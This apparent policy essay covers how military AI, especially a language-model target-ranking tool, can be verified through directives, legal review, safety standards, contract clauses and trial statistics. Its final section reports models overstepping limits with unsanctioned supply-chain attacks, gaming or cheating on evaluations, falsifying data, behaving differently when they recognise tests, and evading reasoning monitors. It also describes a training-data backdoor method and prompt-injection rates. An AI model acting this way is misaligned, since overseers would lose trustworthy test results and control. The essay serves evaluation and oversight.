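The British Ministry of Defence's JSP 936, a directive on "dependable AI" from November 2024, covers AI across defence, including decision-support systems as well as missiles. Project teams must assess ethical and safety risks, plan how they will verify and validate the system, and continue this work throughout its life. Each defence organisation names a senior officer responsible for AI, and projects with more serious risks need approval from higher up. These duties fall on the ministry's teams, and apply to a developer when a team writes them into its contract. The team will usually need the developer's help to supply the evidence.

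Japan's guidelines of June 2025 cover research and development of defence equipment that contains AI. The defence ministry first sorts projects into high and low risk, according to how much the AI influences the equipment's destructive power. High-risk projects then go through a legal and policy review, which rules out lethal weapons that operate with no human involvement, and a technical review, which covers matters such as reliability and whether operators can understand the system. Because the guidelines apply to equipment under development, a commercial language model that the ministry buys ready-made to summarise reports seems to fall outside them.

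India's framework addresses developers most directly. The armed forces launched Evaluating Trustworthy AI (ETAI) in October 2024 for both developers and evaluators of military AI. Its five principles are reliability and robustness, safety and security, transparency, fairness, and privacy. Before handing over a system, a developer can use ETAI to learn what an evaluator will look for. ETAI is guidance, so a developer would face a penalty for ignoring it only if the military made following it a condition of purchase.

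NATO's six principles, which the allies adopted in 2021, are the most general. The reliability principle requires an AI application to have well-defined uses and to be tested within those uses throughout its life. Its wording closely follows the Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles. Each country decides which tests to run, who runs them and which official approves the system, and the NATO principles place no duty on companies.

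The idea of well-defined uses, which NATO and the Pentagon share, is hard to apply to a general-purpose model. An integrator can define the use of the ranking tool quite precisely, but nobody can list in advance everything 100,000 people will type into a chat window.

### Legal review under Article 36

A weapon that passes every technical test can still be illegal. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, therefore requires a state that develops or acquires "a new weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Britain and Japan have joined the protocol, but the United States and India have not. The Pentagon still reviews weapons under its own policies, and its Directive 3000.09 requires a legal review whenever a military service acquires or modifies an autonomous or semi-autonomous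 weapon.

The reviewers have to ask whether troops could use the weapon while distinguishing civilians from combatants, avoiding disproportionate harm to civilians and taking feasible precautions. For AI, much of the answer comes from test results. A lawyer cannot say whether a system distinguishes a launcher from a lorry well enough for use in towns unless somebody has tested it there. The state reviews its own weapons and does not have to publish the result or explain itself to any outside body. Article 36 places no duty on the developer, though a lawyer may need information that only the developer has.

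Whether the article covers decision-support software depends on how one reads "means or method of warfare". One could argue that a ranking tool only gives information, as a map does, and that the person who reads it chooses the method. But a tool that narrows several hundred sites to the ten a commander hears about strongly influences who gets attacked. I find the second argument stronger when troops strike from the top of the list within minutes, and the first stronger when analysts read all the reports anyway. States have not settled the question, so a government can lawfully read the article narrowly and skip the review. Either way, it must obey the law of war in each attack.

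### What the Geneva conference decided

Governments have tried for more than a decade to agree on rules for autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The convention's Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. A group of government experts now has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, but there is no mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity.

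About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which cites Reuters. The convention works by consensus among its 128 members, so a single objection can block a decision. In October, 163 states had backed a UN General Assembly committee's call to negotiate an instrument, but that vote did not require unanimity and was not binding.

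For now, the decision creates no duty to test. Even a binding treaty might not cover the ranking tool, because the talks concern weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that humanitarian law already applies to those weapons.

### Duties and gaps in the American rules

The table shows the American duties by party. The last column lists checks on decision-support systems that the published rules above do not clearly assign to anyone, although a contract or the classified annex to NSPM-11 might.

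| Party | Duty for an autonomous weapon | Duty for a decision-support system | Check with no clear owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Whatever the contract requires | Whatever the contract requires | Telling the military about failures found in the developer's own tests |
| Integrator | Whatever the contract requires | Whatever the contract requires | Requesting a new test after editing the system instructions |
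| Armed service or agency | Test the weapon, retest it after changes, train operators and monitor use | Follow general acquisition rules and the non-binding tenets | Testing the model, instructions and tools together on realistic reports |
| Operational test office | Oversee standards and approve major test plans | Oversee the programmes on its list | Independent testing of tools too small for the list |
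| Senior officials | Approve before development and before fielding, unless exempt or waived | No equivalent approval | Signing a statement that the tool is fit for targeting |
| Military lawyers | Review the weapon's legality | Review it if it counts as a weapon | Judging whether the tool's error rate is low enough for lawful use |
| Commander and operator | Use the weapon as tested and approved | Obey the law of war and follow training | Measuring how often analysts accept a wrong recommendation |

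## How can verification be written as a requirement the product must meet?

NSPM-11 requires military AI to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", but no product can clearly fail that requirement because the four adjectives don't specify anything a tester can measure. Crowell & Moring expects the memorandum's main themes to become requirements in government contracts, so contracting officers will need more exact wording.

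### From an adjective to a pass mark

In the invented example, the army could put this clause in its contract for the ranking tool:

> The tool ranks sites for analysts to review, using written reports about towns in the northern sector. The enemy may have planted some of these reports. Given the reports on a protected site, such as a hospital or an aid store, the tool places the site in the top ten in fewer than 1 in 10,000 cases. The army's test office checks this at 95% confidence, using cases that neither the developer nor the integrator has seen. The army does not install or pay for a version that fails.

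The clause starts with the use because a tool good enough to set a reading order may be too weak to choose targets. In 2021 NSCAI suggested labels stating the narrow task or mission a system was designed and tested for. It also wanted a system's records to include requirements for retesting when someone uses it in a different setting. The conditions in the clause's second sentence would rule out test reports that all came from open desert.

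The clause includes a number because a trained model is right most of the time, not always. Slides from the Naval Air Systems Command, NAVAIR (2021), make this point and conclude that expectations for an AI system must include a likelihood of success. If the clause said "never", every language model would eventually fail it, and the army would end up waiving it.

A tool that returned an empty list would meet the clause. The contract therefore also needs a requirement about finding launchers, such as the earlier one that known sites appear among the first ten entries on 95 of 100 test days. The last two sentences of the clause deal with incentives. An integrator that chose its own test cases would be tempted to choose easy ones, and if failing had no consequences, the army would be under pressure to install the tool anyway.

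Engineers also need a way to find the behaviours that need a requirement. Mutuel (2024), in *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications*, a briefing from the safety office of the Army's Aviation and Missile Command, favours system-theoretic process analysis. Engineers list the actions that the software or a person can take, then ask whether each would be dangerous if omitted, taken, taken at the wrong time, continued for too long or stopped too soon.

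For the ranking tool, the four answers might be a launcher missing from the list, a clinic on the list, a launcher added after it has driven away, and a warehouse still listed after its crates have gone. Each could become a clause with its own number. The method also finds dangers when nothing has broken, such as a tool accurately summarising a planted report. Mutuel describes it as helpful but "not a complete solution" for AI.

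### The level of rigour in MIL-STD-882E

How much checking a piece of software needs depends on what its failure could do. *MIL-STD-882E* (2012), the US Department of Defense's system safety standard, uses a grid to set the amount. The standard applies when a contract requires it, and it covers ready-made commercial software as well as code a contractor writes for the purpose.

The columns of the grid show the severity of the harm. An accident is Catastrophic if it could cause a death or a loss of $10 million or more. Critical accidents include those that could cause a permanent partial disability or put at least three people in hospital. Marginal and Negligible accidents involve lesser injuries and losses.

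The rows show how much control the software has:

- Category 1 software controls dangerous equipment, and nobody can reliably intervene in time.
- Category 2 software leaves time for an independent safeguard to intervene, or displays information on which an operator must act immediately.
- Category 3 software issues a command that someone else has to complete, or supplies safety-critical information for critical decisions. In both cases, redundant and independent safeguards must exist.
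- Category 4 software supplies information for decisions, but nobody has to act on it to avoid an accident.
- Category 5 software has no effect on safety.

| Software's control | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant, fault-tolerant | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4. Influential | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
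| 5. No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The number in each cell is the software criticality index, which sets the level of rigour. Index 5 requires no safety work. At index 4, the programme has to run safety-specific tests. At index 3, it has to run these tests in depth and also analyse the software's requirements and architecture. Index 2 adds an analysis of the design, and index 1 adds an analysis of the code. A joint-service guide, JS-SSA's *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018), explains how to carry out these tasks.

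A wrong ranking can get civilians killed, so the ranking tool belongs in the Catastrophic column. If it only advises analysts, the integrator would probably claim category 4, which gives index 3. But category 4 is for "safety-related" information, and the standard reserves that term for Marginal and Negligible harm. Category 3 fits better and gives index 2, provided the tool has the independent safeguards that category 3 assumes.

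Suppose the army connects the tool to a rocket launcher, so that the top entry on the list goes straight to the weapon. This would also make the tool an autonomous weapon under Directive 3000.09. If nobody can intervene in time, the tool is in category 1 and has index 1. Giving an officer a stop button and a few minutes to use it could move the tool to category 2, but the index would still be 1. The index becomes 2 only if a person has to complete each command and there are independent safeguards.

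Counting a human check therefore reduces the engineering work. A programme manager who adds "an officer confirms each target" to the design can argue for index 2, which does not require code analysis, even if the officer will have no time to consider the targets. The standard offers some protection against this because it ranks ways of reducing risk by effectiveness, places procedures and training in the least effective group, and advises against relying on that group alone when the harm could be Catastrophic or Critical. It is also hard to call analysts an independent safeguard if they read only the tool's own sentence of reasoning.

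Index 1 is a particular problem for language models because their behaviour comes from weights that nobody can analyse as code. If the required work is incomplete, the programme must record the software's contribution to risk as High. The programme manager must then decide whether to pay for the missing work or prepare a formal risk assessment so that a senior official can accept the risk. A user representative must also agree before anyone accepts a High or Serious risk. The standard therefore allows an unanalysed model into service, provided that named people take responsibility for the decision. If the army wants a bad test result to block the product, it has to write that into the contract.

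### Has anyone adapted the standard to AI?

The values above come from the 2012 text. A commercial catalogue of standards lists the Air Force's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023) as the most current version. The Pentagon officials DeLuca and Vega (2024) write in *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response (CHMR)* that Change 1 added a definition of civilian harm and an instruction to put requirements for limiting such harm into specifications and pass them on to subcontractors and vendors. They mention no change to the grid.

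The addition matters for targeting software because the 2012 standard covers "unintentional" death and damage, and a contractor could have argued that a strike on the wrong warehouse was deliberate and so outside its scope. That argument is harder to make now that the text includes civilian harm from military operations.

The standard had no guidance on AI or machine learning, according to slides from a 2023 talk for the defence industry association NDIA. Mutuel judged the Army's existing safety requirements "likely not adapted" to AI and planned to revise the criteria for severity, control and rigour in the command's own regulation. The briefing also listed AI as a subject for a future edition, 882F. By October 2024 a working group had identified 62 gaps in the standard, according to *MIL-STD-882E* (DeLuca and Vega, 2024). The new edition still needed a recommendation from the group and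 approval by the Pentagon's standardization council.

Civilian engineers have the same problem. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) expects them to start with existing risk-management techniques, but finds that machine learning adds enough uncertainty that they also need new ones.

### A short assurance case

The grid sets the amount of work, and an assurance case shows what the work has established. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use in stated conditions. A short one for the ranking tool might look like this:

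> Main claim: the tool is acceptable for ranking sites for analysts to review in the northern sector until 31 March.
>
> 1. The army is running the version that the test office approved. Evidence: the servers reject any configuration the office has not signed.
> 2. The tool places protected sites in the top ten in fewer than 1 in 10,000 cases. Evidence: 30,000 independent trials with no failures.
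> 3. The tool cannot command a drone or a weapon. Evidence: reviewers read the code that sets its permissions, and the network blocked every forbidden call they tried.
> 4. Analysts catch most of the wrong recommendations that remain. Evidence: all the analysts have completed a two-hour course.

The fourth claim fails for lack of evidence, because an attendance record does not show how many wrong recommendations an analyst catches at the end of a night shift. To find out, the army could insert known errors into the list during an exercise and count how many the analysts catch. If they caught all of 60 inserted errors, the army could be 95% confident that analysts miss fewer than 1 in 20 under those conditions.

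The failed claim also affects the grid, because the tool qualified for category 3 partly on the assumption that the analysts were a real safeguard. Until the exercise takes place, the cautious course is to treat the tool as category 2, with index 1. Alternatively, the army could let analysts use the list only to decide what to read first, provided they then read everything.

*Trust by Design?*, a policy brief from December 2025, recommends a similar approach to military AI in general, arguing that trust should take the practical form of "assured reliance, clear claims, evidence and accountability". An assurance case makes it easy to see which claims lack evidence, but only if those claims are in the document. The integrator will often write the case and has an interest in leaving out awkward claims, so a reviewer from outside the programme should ask what is missing as well as check what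 is there.

### Why 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 clean trials

The figure of 30,000 in the second claim comes from a short calculation. Let p be the true rate at which the tool wrongly puts a protected site in the top ten. The chance of one trial without a failure is 1 − p, and the chance of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester looks for the value of p at which such a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

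(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, is about 3/n. If the true rate were higher, the tester would have had less than a 5% chance of seeing no failures.

A run of 300 trials without a failure therefore shows a failure rate below about 1 in 100, and 3,000 such trials show a rate below 1 in 1,000. Showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 takes exactly 29,956. If the tester sees a single failure, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the test needs about 47,000 trials to show the same rate. The tester has to fix the number of trials in advance, because anyone who keeps adding trials until the result looks good will pass too many bad tools.

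By the same reasoning, a small test proves little. If the tool finds the launchers on exactly 95 of 100 test days, it passes the earlier requirement, but its true failure rate could still be about one day in ten.

An error rate of 1 in 10,000 would still mean about one wrong recommendation every ten hours for a system that makes 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour, the rate claimed earlier for Maven. MIL-STD-882E generally treats an accident as "improbable" only when its probability is below one in a million. Showing that for each recommendation would take 3 million trials without a failure.

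The standard states that the failure probability of a software function "cannot be based on historical data". Ordinary software that fails on a case usually fails every time that case recurs, so a past failure rate is a poor guide to future failures unless the same mix of cases comes up again. A tester can partly address this problem by drawing cases at random from the situations the tool will face. The bound then applies only to situations of that kind, and the sample cannot include deceptions the enemy has not yet invented.

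The trials also have to be independent. If the test office writes 300 slightly different reports about each of 100 hospitals, it has 30,000 cases but perhaps not much more information than from 100 trials. Mutuel lists the comprehensiveness of validation among the Army's safety concerns about AI, and many near-copies would not make validation comprehensive.

Adding a check in ordinary code can reduce the number of trials needed. Suppose a separate program deletes from the list every site on the army's register of protected places. If the model wrongly promotes a protected site in 1 case in 100 and the program fails to delete it in 1 case in 100, both fail in 1 case in 10,000, provided the two failures are unrelated. Testers can check each rate with about 300 failure-free trials, although they would need somewhat more to have the same 95% confidence in the combined figure. But both might fail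 on a clinic that opened last week, because neither the reports nor the register would mention it.

### When the model changes every few months

Each new model needs its own clean run. A computer may run 30,000 cases in about a day, but people have to establish the right answer to each one. At ten minutes a case, that would take 5,000 hours, or about three months of full-time work for ten analysts. If the developer released a new model every three months and the army started from nothing each time, those analysts would finish each version just as the next one arrived. To meet Hegseth's deadline of 30 days from public release, the army would need about 30 analysts.

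The army can reuse most of this work for the next version. The cases and their answers remain valid as long as the task and conditions stay the same, so the army can test the next version on them in a day. It can also keep the contract clauses, the list of hazards and the test equipment, as well as its checks on tool permissions if the permissions haven't changed. The previous version's pass does not carry over to the new one. The army should repeat the exercise with the analysts, because a new model may write more persuasive reasons for its mistakes.

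The U.S. Army's *The Safe Advantage* lists questions that Army engineers already ask about each new software release. They ask whether the changes introduce new hazards, new causes of hazards or new safeguards that need their own checks, and whether the changed functions have a control category and a level of rigour. With a language model, engineers cannot answer these questions by reading what changed, so they should assume that a new version brings new causes of hazards. The hazards themselves will often be the same, since a strike on a hospital is just as harmful whichever model recommended it.

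Test cases lose value as the army reuses them. If the integrator learns which ones the old version failed, it can adjust the tool's instructions until the new version passes those cases without getting better at the task. The test office should therefore keep the cases secret and replace some of them each time. Replacing a tenth would mean writing 3,000 new cases, or about three months' work for one analyst. If the cases have never left a secret network, a commercial model is also unlikely to have seen them in training.

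A developer's record could also justify a smaller test. If its last five versions all passed, the army might reasonably expect the sixth to pass. But that expectation depends on the developer continuing to build its models in much the same way, which the army can't see. The contract would therefore have to require the developer to report any change in its training methods, and the army should then run the full test again.

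Failures in use can also supply test cases. In May 2026 a House subcommittee proposed a Pentagon programme to report, track and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities, with protection for people who disclose them, according to *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026). The proposal's details were vague. Testers could turn each incident report into a test case for the next version, but the reports would not give a reliable failure rate, because people can report only the failures they notice.

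### Dividing the work

The Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (GC REAIM), which the Dutch government launched in 2023, calls for "responsibility by design" in its report *Responsible by Design* (2025). Developers would build legal and ethical compliance into a system from the earliest stage of development, and it would be maintained throughout the system's life. The report gives separate guidance to states, militaries and industry.

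This approach suits a missile, whose maker knows the customer and the purpose from the start. But a developer may train a general-purpose language model before any army has asked for it, and can then test only for general faults, such as a tendency to invent facts. The purchase is the army's main opportunity to demand further evidence from the developer and the integrator. SIPRI (2026), a Stockholm peace research institute, published a report on this link between military procurement and responsible AI.

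The contract matters more in the United States now that NSPM-11 has dropped several layers of review before deployment, a change that Small Wars Journal (2026) notes. Under the existing standard MIL-STD-882E, a contract can include a task that requires the contractor to pass safety requirements down to its subcontractors, vendors and suppliers and to define the verification data each must produce. A developer whose model goes into an integrator's system could be one of those suppliers. The contractor and the government both have access to a hazard log, and the government has rights to use its data.

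The Pentagon has published less about how to do this for AI. DefenseScoop (2026) found that in January 2026 the Pentagon AI office's web page on "AI assurance" contained only the words "coming soon". The operational test office had made more progress. Its updated manual called tracking safety and unexpected behaviour in AI systems a "major shift" that the office was assessing.

One sensible division would follow from what each party is able to see:

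- The developer gives the buyer its own test results with each version, including the failures, and reports changes in how it trains the model.
- The integrator tests the model together with its instructions, filters and tools, and writes the assurance case.
- A government test office outside the programme keeps the secret cases, runs the acceptance test and can reject the product.
- The command that uses the tool measures how well its own analysts catch errors, because their workload is part of the conditions.

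The contract would have to assign whichever of these checks the published rules leave without an owner.

### Cost, secrecy and delay

A small integrator would struggle to pay for the 5,000 hours of analysts' time, which could leave the market to the largest companies. The government can reduce the cost by paying for the cases itself and using them to test every supplier's model. The Pentagon has eight suppliers on its classified networks, so it would spread the expense across many models. The level-of-rigour method also saves money, because a tool that sorts routine maintenance requests may need only a short test. But testing will still be expensive even with shared cases, because each new task, language or region needs new ones.

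Secrecy makes it harder for the army and the developer to learn from each other's tests. The army cannot show classified cases to most of the developer's staff, and the developer may not want to give its worst results to a customer that could use them to cancel the contract. The army could describe each failure in general terms, with an invented example, and let a few cleared engineers see the real case. NSCAI found that vendors wanted clearer requirements for monitoring and auditing. The government could publish many of these requirements without revealing anything about its operations, and developers could then build the necessary record-keeping into their products before bidding. If a developer still refuses to share its results, the army can restrict its model to uses that need little rigour.

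The objection to verification that most appeals to the present government is that it causes delay. In NSPM-11, the White House wants the most advanced models available to national security staff "without delay". A limited release would meet much of this objection. The Army's test command used to write each safety release for a particular unit and place, with an expiry date, according to the U.S. Army's *ATEC streamlining Safety Release process to accelerate evaluation*. The command is now speeding up the process for experiments such as Project Flytrap.

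In the invented example, the army could release a new model to one group of analysts after 3,000 clean trials, on condition that they still read every report themselves. Those trials would show an error rate below about 1 in 1,000, which is probably good enough for deciding which reports to read first. The army would allow wider use only after the full 30,000 trials. The expiry date on the limited release has to be enforced, because if commanders renew the release every quarter without further trials, they will have lowered the requirement from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 without anyone deciding that the lower figure is safe.

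## What can testing not show about a large AI model?

If the ranking tool completes 30,000 trials without a failure, the army can use the 3/n calculation to put the tool's error rate below 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence, but only for cases like the ones the testers sampled. War will bring other kinds of cases, and an opponent will look for the ones the testers left out. Unlike a missile, a language model may also behave differently when its input looks like a test.

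### Conditions unlike combat

Every test simplifies real conditions, which can make a system look better or worse than it is. On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported that two OpenAI models had broken into Zero Energy, its simulated company network, in every completed run. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) relays the institute's many caveats, including that no security team responded to the attack and that the simulation ran without one of Windows' protections, which did not work well with it. A configuration mistake also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. But a bigger budget or a person steering the models could have improved their results. An official at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the test as proof that AI can reliably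 break into any well-protected organisation.

AISI's range contained a mistake even though AISI had help from a specialist security company, and combat is much harder to simulate than an office network. The army can give the ranking tool realistic reports in realistic numbers, but it will struggle to reproduce a night when jamming cuts every transcript in half, two drone feeds fail and the analysts have not slept. The tool may make more errors on such a night, when the analysts are least able to catch them.

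AISI's list of caveats is worth copying. A military buyer could require every test report to list the known differences between test conditions and field conditions, and to state whether each one probably makes the result too high or too low.

### Data the developer has never seen

A developer tests its model on the data it has. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff. The new model continued each conversation from a certain point, while another model imitated the replies of the software tools. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a monitor raised 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The company cautions that these counts do not directly measure safety among its customers, because they use the model for different work.

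If tasks from OpenAI's programmers are a poor guide to what other customers do, they are a worse guide to an army's work with informants' notes and intercepted calls. The developer's figures can help a buyer compare two versions of a model, but the buyer cannot get the ranking tool's error rate from them.

The army could run the same kind of replay itself, using last year's reports on its own network. In many cases it will since have learned what was in the warehouse. But it mostly learns the truth about places that somebody later visited or struck, so a launcher that the old process missed may still be missing from the answers used to score the replay.

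### An opponent who keeps trying

An opponent chooses its cases rather than drawing them at random as testers do. The system card's results for prompt injection, or hidden instructions, show how much this matters. Astra withstood 99.79% of these attacks in OpenAI's automated tests. The security company Gray Swan used 1,810 selected attacks, allowed up to 15 attempts in each scenario, and estimated an attack success rate of 8.5%, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

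Both results show progress, but the first looks far more reassuring. Even if only 0.21% of attacks succeed, an opponent who plants 330 unrelated ones has about an even chance that at least one will work. An opponent who can see the results needs fewer, because if the army strikes a decoy, the opponent learns that the story behind it was convincing and can use it again.

Opponents also change their behaviour once they suspect a tool is in use. If their launchers keep getting hit in warehouses, they may move them into car washes. The tool's test result is then out of date, even though the model has not changed. The army can slow this down by having a team of its own people play the opponent and revise their tricks after each round, but they will still think like members of their own army.

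### Behaviour hidden in training

An opponent can also tamper with the model before the army buys it. Developers train on huge amounts of text from the public web, where anybody can publish. An attacker could plant documents that create a backdoor, meaning behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular phrase, called the trigger. Unlike the drift raised as a concern in the Pentagon's memo, a backdoor needs no change to the model after delivery.

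*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured how many documents such an attack takes. The team, mainly from AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document began with normal text, followed by the trigger and then gibberish. The backdoor counted as working if a model wrote gibberish after the trigger and ordinary text without it.

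A hundred poisoned documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every model size. This was surprising because the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training text, which would make large models very hard to poison. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

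The team then trained an existing model to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger followed them. Again, the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. Phrases that resembled the trigger rarely set off the behaviour, so a tester who came close to the right phrase would probably notice nothing. A poisoned ranking tool could pass all 30,000 trials, and the 1 in 10,000 figure would then be correct only for reports without the trigger.

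The experiment undermines the idea that a model is safe because its training data is vast, but it does not show that any military model has a backdoor. Producing gibberish is a crude effect, and a backdoor that quietly dropped one kind of site from a list might take more documents or fail altogether. The leading models are also probably much larger than 13 billion parameters. Continued training on clean text slowly weakened another backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German.

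### One model, two opposite results

In July 2026, during one of AISI's cyber tests, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack on real people who had nothing to do with the test, according to *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with software that other people will install. AISI then built simulations to find out whether other models would also go beyond the targets their task allowed.

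*Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026) describes simulations in which the tested model faces a difficult cybersecurity exercise. Earlier attempts have failed, and somebody seems to have left the internet connection on. Other AI models, mainly Anthropic's Opus 5, invent everything the tested model sees. If the tested model spotted a mistake in the simulation, the supervising model could go back and correct it. AISI switched off the filters that normally block this kind of cyber activity.

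GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on out-of-scope software in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 never did (Help Net Security, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to*, 2026).

OpenAI's test had given the opposite result. The company set extremely hard cybersecurity problems and placed an off-limits service that held the answer next to them. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on that service 55.4% of the time, while Astra never did. Astra's launch page also advertised a 0% rate. A buyer would have judged Astra the safer model from OpenAI's test alone and the more dangerous one from AISI's alone. Both tests were reasonable, but each covered a narrow situation. The system card warns that a zero in the company's test does not establish that Astra would respect every limit in the real world.

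### Small changes in wording

The instructions made a large difference. The system card reports that Astra went out of scope in 60 of 499 runs when AISI's instructions did not mention the internet. When they explicitly excluded it, this happened in 2 of 500, a thirtieth of the earlier rate. (AISI improved the simulation before its September report, so these rates are probably not comparable with the 29.2%.)

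Writing clear instructions is an effective safeguard that takes little effort, but the test result no longer holds once the integrator rewrites those instructions. A failure rate of 2 in 500 would also be far too high for a task that allows only 1 in 10,000.

Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. A military agent that sends its requests to an unattended inbox could create the same problem, so testers should check what happens when no person answers.

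AISI has found that how users phrase their input affects a model's sycophancy, its tendency to agree with them. An analyst who asks "this is a launcher site, isn't it?" may get a different answer from one who asks what is in the warehouse. Testers can try each question in several forms, including leading ones.

### When the model treats its situation as a test

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and testers can sometimes read it. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, had three days with a near-final version of Astra. At a high reasoning setting, Astra's reasoning mentioned that it might be in an evaluation in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. At the highest setting, Astra's rate rose to 50.6%.

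In one of Apollo's tasks, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. Despite this difference, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence either way, because Astra recognised so many of the tests as tests and the testing period was short. If a model behaves well mainly when its input looks like a test, it will behave worse in use than it did in testing.

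Recognising a test can also make a model look worse. AISI considers this the main limitation of its scope study. Astra may have attacked some targets because it had correctly identified them as simulated. If so, the results would be much weaker evidence of how it would behave in the real world.

However, models can be wrong about whether a situation is simulated. In four incidents that Anthropic investigated, Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. According to the system card, models from other companies had also wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before going out of scope in earlier incidents. A military agent that has seen hundreds of exercises could similarly mistake a real alert for an exercise. Clear labels on exercises and operations would help the agent tell them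 apart, but would also make every exercise easy to recognise as a test.

A model can also pass a test by taking a shortcut. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), AISI reported in July 2026 that every model it tested had tried to cheat in its cybersecurity evaluations at least some of the time, and that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of tests. If a test office stored all the reports about launchers in one folder and the tool could see the folder's name, the tool could get a perfect score without reading any of them. Testers therefore need to check how a system reached its answers as well as how many were right.

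### What simulated crises show

Rivera and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, made models the leaders of imaginary countries and found that several tended to escalate simplified conflicts. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive, and their choices depended strongly on how the researchers framed the scenario.

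Payne (2026) argues in *AI Arms and Influence* that such studies typically used single decisions or simplified rewards. In his own experiment, three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally, the game imitated an accident by replacing a chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only the side that had taken the action knew it was accidental.

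No model gave way or withdrew, even under acute pressure, although they sometimes reduced the level of violence. Strategic nuclear attacks were rare but did occur. Without a deadline, Claude won all its games against the other models and GPT-5.2 won none. With a deadline, Claude won only a third and GPT-5.2 won three quarters. Each of these figures comes from just four to eight games, so the size of the deadline effect is very uncertain.

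These results do not show that a decision-support system would push a commander towards nuclear war. The models were playing to win, and no person had to approve their moves. They also played only against each other, so the tournament cannot show whether people under the same rules would have been more restrained. Lamparth's comparison with experts is better evidence on that point, but it used older models. The ranking tool in the invented example does not choose between negotiation and attack.

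The experiments are more relevant to software that proposes courses of action. If such a tool recommends an attack when the prompt includes a deadline, the commander needs to know whether the enemy's behaviour or just the deadline prompted the advice. Testers can find out by running the same situation with and without a deadline. They should test the army's own version of the tool, because that version's instructions may suppress or strengthen the deadline's effect.

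### What the available checks can add

Independent testers find problems that developers miss. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent that year. CAISI's experts first thought that attackers could not use the flaws, but after further work they built an attack that succeeded about half the time. Outside testers, however, depend on the access the developer gives them. Apollo could see Astra's reasoning for only two of its three days of testing and could not see GPT-5.6 Sol's at all.

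Reading a model's written reasoning is the easiest way to check how it reached an answer, but this is becoming less reliable. OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to mention misbehaviour in its reasoning, and that Astra can sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers instruct it to. Researchers can also study the numbers inside a model while it works. OpenAI is investigating monitors that use these numbers, but does not yet present them as a replacement for reading the written reasoning. For now, studying these numbers may give testers clues about where to look, but testers cannot use it to certify that a model has no backdoor.

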